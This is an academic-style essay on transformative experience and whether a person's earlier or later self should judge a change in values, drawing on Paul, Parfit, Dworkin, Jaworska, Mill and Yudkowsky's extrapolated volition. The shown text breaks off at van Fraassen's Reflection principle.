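# Transformative experience and whose endorsement validates a change of values

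## Transformative experience and the question of who judges changed values

A transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes their core values. The standard example is having a first child. Other examples are religious conversion, combat, emigration, and gaining or losing a sense such as hearing. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the idea its present form in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. She argued that people cannot rationally choose such experiences in the usual way, by imagining what life would be like afterwards.

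Most of the debate that followed concerned this claim about choice, but it also raises a different question that is harder to set aside. After an experience changes what someone cares about, they may judge the change differently than they did when they chose it. The earlier self and the later self are the same person before and after the change, treated as two standpoints from which to judge it. Either self can give or withhold endorsement, meaning approval of a set of values or of the change that led to them. If the two disagree, whose endorsement shows that the new values are an improvement, or does neither? The question matters for ordinary decisions about careers and children, for theories that define a person's good as what that person would want after reflection, and for proposals to build AI systems that would serve those reflective wants.

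### Epistemic and personal transformation

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative for a person if it is of a kind new to that person and having it is the only way to find out what it is like. Her stock example is the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When Mary first sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Tasting durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, for the first time has the same effect on a smaller scale.

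An experience is personally transformative if it changes a core preference or how people understand who they are. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, reserves the strict sense of "transformative" for experiences that are both epistemically and personally transformative. She describes the personal change as growing out of the epistemic one. Once people know what the new thing is like, they can imagine possibilities they couldn't imagine before, and what they discover shifts their values. She adds that they are still, strictly speaking, the same person afterwards.

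Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of the book, illustrates the difficulty by imagining someone with a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and permanent. It brings immortality, speed and new senses, but vampires must avoid sunlight and drink animal blood. All of this person's friends, people with similar interests and lives, have already accepted. They love it and report that life now has a purpose it lacked before, and that no human can understand why. The person deciding cannot imagine life as a vampire and so cannot compare it with the present one. The friends' enthusiasm helps less than it seems to, because they now have the preferences of vampires. In the *Précis*, Paul raises the possibility that the bite itself may have twisted their desires.

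Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that the choice to have a first child has the same structure. Guides for prospective parents encourage them to picture themselves in five or ten years and to ask whether a baby would make a happy life happier. Paul thinks this exercise is close to fiction. People without children have never felt the attachment to their own newborn, or the physical and hormonal upheaval that comes with it, and babysitting a niece is too different to teach them what being a parent would be like. The experience also changes most people's priorities, so they cannot say beforehand how much a career or a partner will matter to them once they have a child.

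### Where expected-value choice fails

Paul's target is a particular account of rational choice, the one that decision theorists use. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, breaks it into four steps. The person takes one of the available options and assigns a value to each of its possible outcomes. The person then estimates how probable each outcome is, given that option. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up the products gives the option's expected value:

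EV(option) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Finally, the person repeats the calculation for every other option and picks the one with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry illustrates the arithmetic with a sports bet. A $100 bet has a 50% chance of winning $105 and a 50% chance of losing the stake, so its expected value is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50. Not betting has an expected value of $0, so a person who maximizes expected value bets. Paul accepts that real people can use rough values and probabilities instead of precise ones.

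Her first objection concerns the v terms. If part of an outcome's value lies in what it is like to live it, and the person cannot know what it is like, then one of the v's is missing. A guess might be close to the true value by luck, but Paul holds that nothing would make it reasonable. Deciding on the other values alone (money, sleep, the wish to pass on one's genes) does not help, because the unknown value could be high or low enough to outweigh them all. Decision theorists' rules for choosing under ignorance do not help either. Under maximin a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and under maximax the option whose best outcome is best. Both rules work without probabilities but still require a value for each outcome. Describing the outcomes as "delicious" or "disgusting" does not supply those values, since someone who has never had the experience does not know how intense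 the delight or the disgust would be.

The second objection would hold even if every v were known. A value is always somebody's rating, and a personally transformative experience changes the ratings. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks her audience to imagine a contented person who has no children, wants none, and gives parenthood a low rating. In her example, all the research and testimony agree that this person, on becoming a parent, would rate parenthood far above childless life. If the aim is to maximize utility, the person should apparently replace the present self with the future one, but if it is to respect the person's actual preferences, the forecast is irrelevant. The formula takes only one set of v's, and further facts about parenthood will not determine whose to use.

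Paul's book describes a neighbour, once a vegetarian Buddhist, who was made a vampire against her will and now loves it too. The bite caused her approval, and would have done so whatever she had wanted before. Paul asks which preferences matter more, the ones a person has as a human or the ones she would have after being bitten.

Some decision theorists see no puzzle here. In the standard theory, people choose by their current preferences, and Villiger reports Yoaav Isaacs's argument that transformative choices are then just choices under a great deal of uncertainty. This does yield a definite instruction, but by letting the earlier self decide, which is one of the answers in dispute.

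### What testimony can supply

The most common reply to Paul addresses her first objection. Elizabeth Harman argues in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015) that people can imagine pregnancy and parenthood in advance, and that even if they could not, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what others say about the value of these experiences. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa make the same point by arguing that Paul conflates knowing what an experience is like with estimating how good it is. Few people know what prolonged torture is like, but nobody needs to undergo it to estimate how bad it is.

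Dougherty and colleagues' main example is the Mystery Closet, a fairground attraction that gives customers an experience almost none of them has had before. Entry is free, and all of its thousands of customers have greatly valued the experience. Mary cannot know what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would like it, and it would be rational for her to go in. Dougherty and colleagues add two other sources of evidence. People can watch how others behave, just as they can see that a dog racing about on a beach is enjoying itself. They can also reason from similar experiences. For example, a childless kindergarten teacher who loves being around children, and does not much mind the unpleasant tasks, has some grounds for predicting how parenthood would suit him.

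Paul replies that choosing in this way leaves out the person who chooses. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but stays childless only because surveys suggest that parents are, on average, less satisfied with their lives. Paul calls this decision bizarre, and in later work she treats it as a failure of authenticity. Dougherty and colleagues seem to have the better argument. A person who changes her mind after learning how things went for others has learned something about her own prospects, and acting on it is not inauthentic. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, in which people predicted their own future feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. The evidence about parenthood is mixed and hard to apply to a single case, but these difficulties are not specific to transformative choices.

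None of this answers the second objection, as the Mystery Closet example illustrates. The example works because the customers presumably come out with the same tastes they had when they went in, so their reports can guide anyone who shares those tastes. Suppose instead that the closet implants a love of closets. Every customer would still come out delighted, and Mary could still correctly predict that she would be too, but she would not have learned whether that is a reason to go in. Similarly, evidence that a reluctant woman's preferences "will be satisfied" by parenthood is ambiguous if parenthood replaces those preferences, because it may be about the wishes she has now or the wishes she would acquire.

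Dougherty and colleagues concede that a shift in preferences raises a genuine problem that standard decision theory does not resolve. They claim only that the problem is old and does not depend on epistemic transformation. That seems right, and it makes the problem worse. If the problem does not depend on ignorance, better information will not remove it, and even a person with perfect foresight would face it in full.

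### Idealized selves and long reflection

One might still think that the later self is better placed to judge. It has usually seen more, so perhaps its verdict is the one the earlier self was trying to reach. A family of theories in metaethics, the study of what value judgements are about, builds on this thought. According to idealizing subjectivism, something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after an idealization, meaning a real or imagined improvement of their knowledge, reasoning or experience. The "because" means that the idealized self's attitudes make the thing valuable, rather than merely revealing a value it already had. The attraction of this view is that people can be wrong about what is good for them even if values don't exist independently of what people care about.

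The idea of extrapolated volition is common sense in simple cases. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his volition, which is for box B because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. Extrapolated volition extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had done more of their growing up together. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree, which is what "coherent" refers to in the title. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an encyclopedia article on the version for a single person, lists three directions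 of improvement: more factual knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. The values a person would have after these improvements are their extrapolated values.

The values a person would come to hold can be close to their present ones or far from them. At what Yudkowsky calls a short distance, people would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, as Fred would about the boxes. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. Suppose Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve, sincerely believing that Steve is a danger to others, when his real motive is hatred. With less hatred and more insight, Fred would be horrified at his earlier self, and most people will side with the later Fred. At a long distance, the present self finds the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky imagines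 Fred as a hunter-gatherer who must say what the code of an AI should be. Fred would need years of schooling before he could answer, different possible Freds would give different answers, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them.

Reflection that goes that far begins to look like a transformative experience. It may teach a person things that can be learned only by going through it, such as what it is like to think in a way that once seemed foreign, and it may change their core values. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry counts religious conversion among its examples of transformative experience, and notes that universities seem to strive for something similar in their students. Reflection can be transformative even though it is slow. Love can transform two people over decades although no single dinner does, and *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues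 that many transformative experiences build up gradually. Not all reflection qualifies. Finding out which box holds the diamond does not transform anyone, and a person might think for years and return to their old values with better reasons for them. But the more thorough the idealization a theory calls for, the more likely the person is to end up caring about different things.

Paul's two difficulties also arise within the theory that seemed to avoid them. The earlier self may be unable to grasp what a life by the extrapolated values would be like, and by the time anyone can grasp it, the standard for judging it has changed. Yudkowsky anticipated this conflict and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. The abolitionists among them might rejoice that slavery had ended, yet most would recoil at marriages between black and white people. He expects that, however well things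 go, something in humanity's future would horrify people alive today, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. His example favours the later values, since few readers today share the horror of 1800. But horror would also be the right response to a future that had gone wrong, and from the earlier standpoint a good future and a bad one may look alike.

Arbital's article addresses part of this problem by imagining a pill that makes people think it right to murder children. The pill would not make murdering children right, and a person's later approval would not be a reason to take it. The theory therefore determines what is right for a person by extrapolating the mind they have at a given moment, before any pill, and it excludes arguments that work by hacking the brain. This rules out the murder pill but leaves open how to tell an argument that improves a mind from one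 that merely alters it, and whether the earlier or the later self should make that distinction.

### Ana's choice

An invented example isolates the disagreement. Ana can keep her present values and live by them (Stay), or reflect at length and live by whatever values she then holds (Change). She knows in advance how her selves before and after reflection would each rate the two lives on a scale from 0 to 10, so Paul's first objection, which depends on a missing value, does not apply.

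| | Stay | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 6 | 2 |
| Later self | 1 | 9 |

If Ana stays, she will keep her present values and rate her life 6 and the alternative 2. If she changes, she will have the new values and rate her life 9 and the alternative 1. Either way, her later self will be glad of the choice and think the other option would have been a mistake.

If Fred takes box A, he will wish he had taken box B, and if he takes box B, he will be content. His later approval singles out box B because he wants a diamond throughout. Ana has no constant desire like this by which to judge both options. She will be glad of whichever one she picks and won't regret it, so advice to choose what she will be glad of, or to avoid what she will regret, can't help her decide.

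The change is self-ratifying, meaning that it produces a self who approves of it whether or not it was an improvement. A pill that installed the later self's tastes would give the same bottom row in the table, so the later self's 9 is not enough evidence that Ana reflected well. Her earlier self's 6 is no better evidence, because it comes from the values that the reflection would call into question.

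There are five main answers to whose approval should count. If the earlier self decides, Ana should stay, because her present values are the only ones she has to choose by. If the later self decides, she should change, because the later self has done the reflecting and will live with the result. If the two are weighed together, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes, the verdict depends on how much weight each receives. If what matters is how Ana's values shift, the change is acceptable when it comes through something like evidence and argument, and unacceptable when it comes through manipulation or damage. If neither self's approval decides, the answer may depend on what is in fact good for Ana or, as Paul suggests, on whether Ana wants to discover who she would become.

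## The case for the earlier self

Ana's earlier self rates staying as she is at 6 and changing at 2. One reason to decide by these ratings is that only her earlier self can consent. The later self will not exist unless Ana agrees to reflect, and approval given afterwards cannot authorize what has already happened. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's agreement before operating, and the patient's gratitude afterwards does not count as consent.

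The earlier self also has something to lose. People express their values in projects that take years, such as raising children in a faith, building up a union or finishing a book. If Ana no longer cares about her projects after her reflection, she will abandon them, and her later self will be content without them. That contentment is no compensation to Ana now, because she wants the projects finished.

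The case is most persuasive when the change would be a corruption. Someone who has taken Arbital's murder pill, which makes people want to murder, will approve of the change, so only the earlier self can object. The earlier self may be wrong, but its objection, unlike the later approval, is not an effect of the pill.

### Parfit's young Russian

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as only a "corrupted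 later self". By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly believe the promise still binds her. This is puzzling, because people can normally release others from any promise made to them. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement. A smoker can ask a friend never to give them a cigarette, however much they beg, and some psychiatric patients ask their doctors in advance to override refusals they expect to make when ill. But Parfit stipulates that the middle-aged husband is of sound mind. So his wife can think he is unable to release her only if she believes that he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

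Parfit's theory of personal identity supplies that sense. He holds that a person's survival consists in psychological connections, such as memories and traits of character, which vary in strength. When they have weakened enough, it can be natural to say that a later self has replaced an earlier one. Parfit's successive selves are therefore more separate than two standpoints within one life. The wife loves the young man she married, and her promise to him resembles a promise to someone now dead to look after his children, in that nobody alive can release her from it.

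Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's view of promises for the sake of argument and draws other consequences for the couple. On that view, people can bind only their present selves. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, the young man signed away an inheritance that was not his to give. The wife has changed over the same twenty years, so she may no longer be the self who promised. She may not even be his wife, since marriage vows lapse at death and, on this way of talking, the man she married has died. Beck allows that some connections to their earlier selves survive in both of them. The wife then keeps some obligation and the husband keeps some right to release her from it, and Beck sees no way to tell whether the two cancel out.

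The point about the inheritance weakens any attempt to base the earlier self's authority on Parfit's theory. If the young and the middle-aged Russian are one person, he can change his mind like anyone else, and if they are two, the younger one is giving away another man's property. Parfit's own claim is narrower and survives this objection. He argues that the wife can owe the young man a loyalty that the older man cannot cancel. It does not follow that the young man's values were better, or that the older man has any reason to live by them.

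The example is also persuasive partly because readers sympathize with the young man's cause. Suppose instead that a young landowner fears he will turn socialist and makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away. In middle age, after years of living among the peasants, he begs her to let him give it to them. She is in the same position as the wife in Parfit's story, but far fewer readers will want her to refuse.

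### Outcomes and procedures

The young Russian rejects his future values without asking how he will come to hold them. Even if he spent twenty years studying agriculture and concluded that the peasants would gain more from schools and fair leases than from the land itself, his wife's promise would still apply. This is an outcome version of the earlier self's authority, in which the earlier self uses its present values to accept or reject the values a change would produce. In a procedure version, the earlier self judges only how the values change. It might approve of evidence and open argument, rule out drugs and threats, and then accept whatever values an approved procedure yields.

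The two versions can lead to different choices even when nothing is uncertain. If Ana judges outcomes, she stays because of the 2 in her table. If she judges procedures and thinks long reflection is a good way for her to form her values, she goes ahead, even though she knows it leads to a life she would dislike by her current values.

Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on humanity's extrapolated wishes belongs with the procedure version. His definition includes the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so people's present wishes control the method of idealization but can't be used to veto its results. Such wishes are meta-preferences, preferences about which preferences to have or how they should change. Meta-preferences play a similar role in Arbital's account of what is right for a single person, which uses conditions the person would endorse to distinguish valid arguments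 from those that merely change minds.

This compromise is attractive because Ana can refuse the murder pill and still let an argument persuade her, relying in both cases on standards she already holds. It also keeps the consent requirement, since she agrees to the procedure before it starts.

But Ana's actual attitudes may not single out one procedure for reflection. She wants to hear from people who disagree with her, but also to avoid people who could talk her into anything. She would like to reflect calmly, yet suspects that she sees injustice clearly only when she is angry. She might design quite different procedures on different days, or after reading different books. She cannot choose among them by reflecting in the best way, because she is unsure which way is best. This would not matter if every procedure that tempts her led to the same values. That is possible, but nobody has shown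 it, and cases where a chance meeting or a single book changed the course of someone's life count against it.

Even if Ana's meta-preferences were definite, it would not be obvious why they should govern everything else she cares about. Suppose she wants her values to be consistent, and the procedure she favours would remove her special concern for her brother because she can't reconcile it with her other principles. The wish for consistency and the love of her brother are both attitudes she has now. If the wish determines the procedure, it will always override attitudes that conflict with it, and she has not been given a reason why it should. She might sensibly reason the other way and conclude that a procedure that would take away that love is a bad one.

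Once Ana reasons like that, she is judging outcomes again. A defender of the procedure version can forbid this, but then Ana's opinions about method become the only part of her outlook that nothing can correct. Allowing it shrinks the difference between the two versions. There is some reason to give opinions about method extra weight, since people form them partly to guard against errors in their other opinions. A scientist who approves an experimental design, for example, should not discard it because they dislike the result. But the scientist has an independent fact to discover, and Ana has none if her idealized attitudes are the source of value.

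### Dworkin's argument from autonomy

Disputes between earlier and later selves become practical when someone develops dementia. A competent person can leave an advance directive, which gives instructions for their medical care when they can no longer make decisions. Agnieszka Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, describes the orthodox order of priority. Those who decide for the patient should follow the directive if there is one. If there isn't, they should try to work out what the patient would have chosen, and if they lack the information to do that, they should consider what would generally be good for the patient. The law first developed this approach for conditions such as the persistent vegetative state, in which patients have no current interests that could conflict with their earlier ones, but many people with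 dementia do have such interests.

In *Advance Directives*, which defends giving weight to patients' present preferences, Carter (2022) retells the best-known case. As a medical student, the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now needs that treatment, should her doctors let her die?

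Dworkin answers that the directive binds them. He had already set out his argument in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986). He begins by asking why anyone should respect choices that seem bad for the person who makes them. On what he calls the evidentiary view, the reason is that people usually know their own interests best. He objects that autonomy also covers choices people know to be against their interests. Smokers who wish they did not smoke are free to carry on, and a patient may turn down treatment so that someone who needs it more can have it. Dworkin therefore prefers an integrity view, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by a coherent sense of character and conviction.

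Dworkin argues that people with serious dementia have lost this general capacity, so respect for autonomy gives no reason to follow their present choices. It does give a reason to follow their earlier ones, because people who care about the shape of their whole lives will care how those lives end. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. He requires an actual past decision made with the present circumstances in mind, not a guess based on the patient's former habits.

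Dworkin tests the idea with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If the man is competent when he pleads for a transfusion, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he would recover his sanity afterwards, Dworkin thinks giving him the blood would violate his autonomy even though he is asking for it. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so regret can't explain the difference. Dworkin explains it by arguing that only the competent man's plea counts as a fresh exercise of autonomy.

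Dworkin admits that the argument has "austere consequences". If a patient pleads for life-prolonging care that they refused in a document signed years earlier, the argument implies that their right to autonomy requires doctors to withhold it. Doctors may be unable to bring themselves to do this, and they may have other good reasons to treat the patient, but Dworkin insists that treatment would infringe the patient's autonomy.

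As Carter explains, Dworkin later added an argument from the patient's own good. People have experiential interests in things they enjoy, and critical interests in things that make their lives better as a whole. Margo still enjoys plenty of things, but Dworkin thinks she can no longer form an opinion about what would make her life a success. Her directive records the last opinion she formed, so he thinks following it serves her interests as well as her autonomy.

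Dworkin and Parfit give the earlier self authority for opposite reasons. In Parfit's example, the Russian's wife can think herself bound because the man she promised has, in a sense, gone. Dworkin assumes that a patient with dementia is the same person throughout, and concedes that many of his conclusions would fall if that were false. His argument supports the earlier self's authority only when the later self has lost the capacity for autonomy. The middle-aged Russian has not lost it, so on Dworkin's principles his change of mind counts. If reflection leaves Ana at least as able to direct her life, then by Dworkin's reasoning her later self could overrule her earlier one.

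### Present interests and the capacity to value

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees with Dworkin and argues that the present patient should come first. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she held that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Her *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) gives two kinds of reason.

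People who write directives often mispredict how they will feel later. Research on such predictions, known as affective forecasting, has found that they tend to overestimate how much illness and injury would harm their well-being. Many people who acquire disabilities adjust to them, and doctors and caregivers report that patients with dementia often adapt to a life very unlike the one they used to value. Dresser also argues that the patient's concerns will have changed. Many patients will have forgotten the values behind the directive, and they may express new preferences in their words and behaviour. She concludes that the law should limit the power of directives and that families and doctors should reject options that would be painful or distressing to the patient.

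An earlier self who forecasts badly should be better informed, and Dresser recommends that people planning their care read accounts by those living with dementia. But bad forecasting doesn't justify taking the decision away from an earlier self who is well informed. Someone might know that she would be as cheerful as Margo and still find the prospect degrading, and Dworkin's case for following her directive would be just as strong. Dresser's point about changed concerns applies even to her, but it depends on the disputed claim that values a person can no longer hold have stopped mattering to how well her life goes.

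Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), disputes Dworkin's description of the patients. As she explains in her encyclopedia entry, his notion of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in complicated circumstances, and dementia often separates the two. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may have such poor short-term memory that she is constantly confused, yet still be convinced that her family matters or that it is good to help others. She needs someone, such as a relative or doctor, to carry out her values for her. If she once prized independence above everything and refused life-prolonging treatment for that reason, but now values her ties to her family, Jaworska thinks her present values should prevail.

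Valuing something, in Jaworska's sense, involves more than wanting it. Carter lists three marks of valuing: people think their values are correct, their self-worth depends on them, and they think it important to realize them regardless of the effect on their own experience. A patient can want a biscuit without meeting these conditions, but one who is ashamed of failing to help a neighbour probably meets them.

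Carter suggests that Dworkin might answer by comparing dementia to a powerful hallucinogen, since both alter the mind and someone on the drug may sincerely express values that nobody would treat as really theirs. Carter rejects this answer because it takes authentic values to be those that fit a coherent life story, and illness, loss and new information disrupt such stories all the time. At eighteen, Carter was certain that life would be incomplete without a career in music, but later gave up that belief, partly because the band was bad. If a break with former values were enough to make new ones inauthentic, the new values people acquire in the ordinary course of growing up would be inauthentic too. Carter concludes that those who decide for a patient should look for what the patient would authentically prefer, taking into account the patient's present settled dispositions, and that in many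 cases this means overruling the directive.

Jaworska's argument is the stronger objection to Dworkin because it starts from his own reason for valuing autonomy. If autonomy matters because it lets people live by their convictions, it is hard to see why a patient who has convictions but needs help acting on them should lose her say. Her argument would not help a patient who has no values left and merely enjoys her days, as Margo perhaps does. In that case, authority returns to the earlier self under Jaworska's threshold, as it does under Dworkin's.

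### Whether former values still count

In *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024), Andrew Franklin-Hall shifts the debate from life-and-death decisions to whether former values can still affect what is good for someone now. One of his examples is Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and lives at home with help. She has been giving family heirlooms to friends and neighbours and enjoys it, though keeping them in the family used to mean a great deal to her.

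Franklin-Hall attributes to Dresser a view he calls presentist, on which the heirlooms no longer matter to Ms. Bell's good because she can no longer take an interest in keeping them. The threshold views of Dworkin and Jaworska give her present outlook sole authority until her capacity falls below a certain level, at which point her former values regain their authority. Franklin-Hall finds this return strange. Suppose that at 85 Ms. Bell has stopped caring about the heirlooms but still cares about pleasing people, and that by 88 she cares about nothing. On a later version of Jaworska's view, which sets the threshold at the capacity to care, passing on the heirlooms would not benefit her at 85 but would benefit her again at 88.

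Franklin-Hall proposes examining values one at a time. An observer should normally go by a person's current values because they are revisions of the old ones and reflect how the person has most recently made up their mind. Someone has revised a value only if they are answerable for dropping it, meaning that it makes sense to ask them why. This requires that they can still understand and appreciate the old value's appeal. Don once meant to stay a bachelor for life, but he is now delighted with his wife and child and finds his old outlook alien. He can still see what appealed to him about a life without family duties, so his old value has lapsed. Mr. O'Connor was a devout man who thought it wrong to withhold lifesaving care, but Alzheimer's disease has worn away his ability to follow his former religious reasoning. Grieving for his wife, he now says he is ready to die. If he really can't understand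 his old convictions, he has not changed his mind about them, and they still have some bearing on what is good for him.

Former values do not bind as a directive would. Mr. O'Connor's present concerns count too, and Franklin-Hall would discount a former value that rested on a false forecast. When old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the person as they were just before the illness, watching their present life with sympathy, and asking what they would want if about to take their present self's place. He admits that this leans towards the earlier self, but thinks only the unimpaired self can consider both points of view.

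Jennifer Hawkins has defended a requirement that would exclude former values altogether. In her view, something can benefit a person directly at a given time only if they respond well to it then, or would if they knew of it. Franklin-Hall replies with the example of Jay, who left his family and longs for his daughter's forgiveness. She leaves him a message forgiving him, but he is so ill when he hears it that it only irritates him, and he dies before recovering. It seems wrong to say that her forgiveness did him no good. The example shows that what benefits someone should not depend on a passing mood. It shows less about Ms. Bell, because her new outlook is more than a mood, and a presentist could accept the verdict on Jay and still deny that she has any interest left in the heirlooms.

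Emily Walsh argues that observers tend to blame a dementia patient's new preferences on failing faculties, when living with dementia may itself be a transformative experience and the preferences may come from what it has taught the patient. Franklin-Hall accepts that such experience could have changed the person's mind, which is partly why he imagines the unimpaired self looking at the present life. But he thinks observers can sometimes reasonably infer the cause, especially when someone has stopped caring about people they loved.

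However, answerability does not protect the earlier self from every corruption. A pill could change what someone values but leave their understanding of the old values intact. Paul's vampire neighbour may remember well why she was a vegetarian. Franklin-Hall asks whether people can reconsider their former values, not whether they were responsible for the original change, so the neighbour would apparently count as having revised hers. Because he leaves manipulation aside, his account needs a further condition on how values change to deal with cases like hers.

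### The ancient Greeks and lock-in

An earlier self with enough power could lock in its values, making them the standard so that later changes of mind are ignored or prevented. Arbital illustrates lock-in by imagining the ancient Greeks giving instructions to a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. They would have told it to promote personal virtues as they understood them, such as a glorious death in battle. People today who wrote down their own favourite values would be in the same position. They might want to adjust the wording after a little more discussion, and they would not want an off-the-cuff definition to hold for a million years.

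The argument does not require modern values to be better than Greek ones, though the example seems to rely on that assumption. A defender of the earlier self can reject it, since a Greek warrior might see in a society that prizes comfort what the young Russian saw in his middle-aged self. Arbital's reply requires only that the Greeks were clever enough to notice that people change their minds and that they themselves might not be right about everything. Anyone who admits this has a reason, by their own present standards, not to make those standards permanent.

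The lock-in objection does not show that Ana must reflect, because if she stays as she is this year, she can reconsider next year, and she binds nobody else. By contrast, the Greeks would have bound everyone who came after them, and an AI system that served only its users' initial preferences could treat every later change of mind as an error to resist. Lock-in is therefore a much stronger objection to giving the outcome version permanent force than to an individual declining a particular change.

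The procedure version leaves more room for correction, but mistakes in the procedure itself become permanent. The Greeks could have told the machine to work out what they would value if they knew more and argued longer, by methods they approved of. They might then have learned to care less about glory in battle. But if they had also specified that only free men could take part in the argument and that an oracle would settle disputes, they could never have corrected their mistakes about who deserves a hearing. Those mistakes would probably have shaped their conclusions about virtue as well, even though their views on virtue were open to revision.

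The Greeks could have allowed the procedure to amend itself, as some constitutions do. That helps if the starting procedure is fairly open, but if only free men may vote on the rules, they may never vote to admit anyone else. Using the procedure the Greeks would choose if they were wiser would not solve the problem either, because they would first have to say what makes them wiser, and each of several very different procedures could produce people who approve of it.

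The protection the procedure version gives therefore depends on the meta-preferences people start with. Someone may sincerely want never to hear an argument against their faith, and may approve only of procedures that screen such arguments out. If the earlier self's actual attitudes are the only standard, this person has made no mistake. Most people who worry about the Greeks would want to say that this person is mistaken, but to do so they must appeal to something other than what the person now endorses.

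## The case for the later self

One might try to show that a believer who screens out every argument against their faith is mistaken by asking what they would think after hearing the arguments. This means consulting a later self, real or imagined. The later self is worth consulting because it knows more. After Ana reflects, she will have lived by both sets of values and can say what each was like and why she gave one up, which her earlier self could only predict.

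Someone who grew up with a racial prejudice and lost it by working alongside the people they had despised can usually explain what they got wrong. They believed false things about those people and had never imagined what their lives were like. The earlier self could not have explained, in the same way, what the later self overlooks. When one self understands this much more than the other, few people would give them an equal say in whether the change was good.

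Consenting to a change and judging how it turned out are separate tasks, so the need for the earlier self's consent is no objection to letting the later self judge the result. A patient, for example, consents before an operation and finds out afterwards whether it helped.

### Mill's competent judges

The classic version of this thought comes from John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill held that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends, which critics called a doctrine fit for pigs. He answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and proposed a test. One pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of those who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. It is superior in quality if they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent. If they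 disagree, the majority decides.

Mill thought that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that fools are more satisfied with their lives. If a fool disagrees, Mill argued, it is because the fool knows only one side of the question. Ana's later self seems to have the same advantage over her earlier self of knowing both sides.

Mill's judges must be equally acquainted with both pleasures and equally capable of enjoying both, so a later self does not qualify merely by coming later. He used this condition to answer the objection that many people start out with a youthful enthusiasm for everything noble and then sink into indolence and selfishness. They have known both ways of life and seem to have chosen the lower. Mill replied that they had already lost the capacity for the higher one, which dies when a person's work and company give it no exercise. This may have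 happened to Parfit's Russian. In middle age he remembers his ideals, but if they no longer move him, he is not a competent judge of them.

Paul's vampires suggest that the condition is very demanding. They have all been human and all prefer being vampires, but because they must avoid sunlight and crave blood, they are not equally capable of enjoying a summer picnic. A similar doubt applies to Ana's later self, who rates her former life 1. She would give the same rating whether she had seen through its attractions or lost the ability to feel them.

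Mill's condition can also make his test circular. If the only sign that people have lost the capacity for higher pleasures is that they prefer lower ones, no preference could count against his ranking. He needs separate evidence of the loss, such as an inability to follow or be moved by the books they used to love. The test works best for someone who has lived in both the city and the country and still enjoys each, and worst for transformative experiences, because they change what a person is able to enjoy. Mill also limited the test to how agreeable a way of life is, setting aside its moral character and consequences, so it would not tell Ana whether to care more about justice or about her brother.

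### Deferring to future beliefs

There is a more exact argument for deference in the theory of belief. Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a principle called Reflection that he had proposed eleven years earlier. Let P be a person's probabilities now and pₜ the same person's probabilities at a later time t. For any claim A, the principle requires that

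P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x

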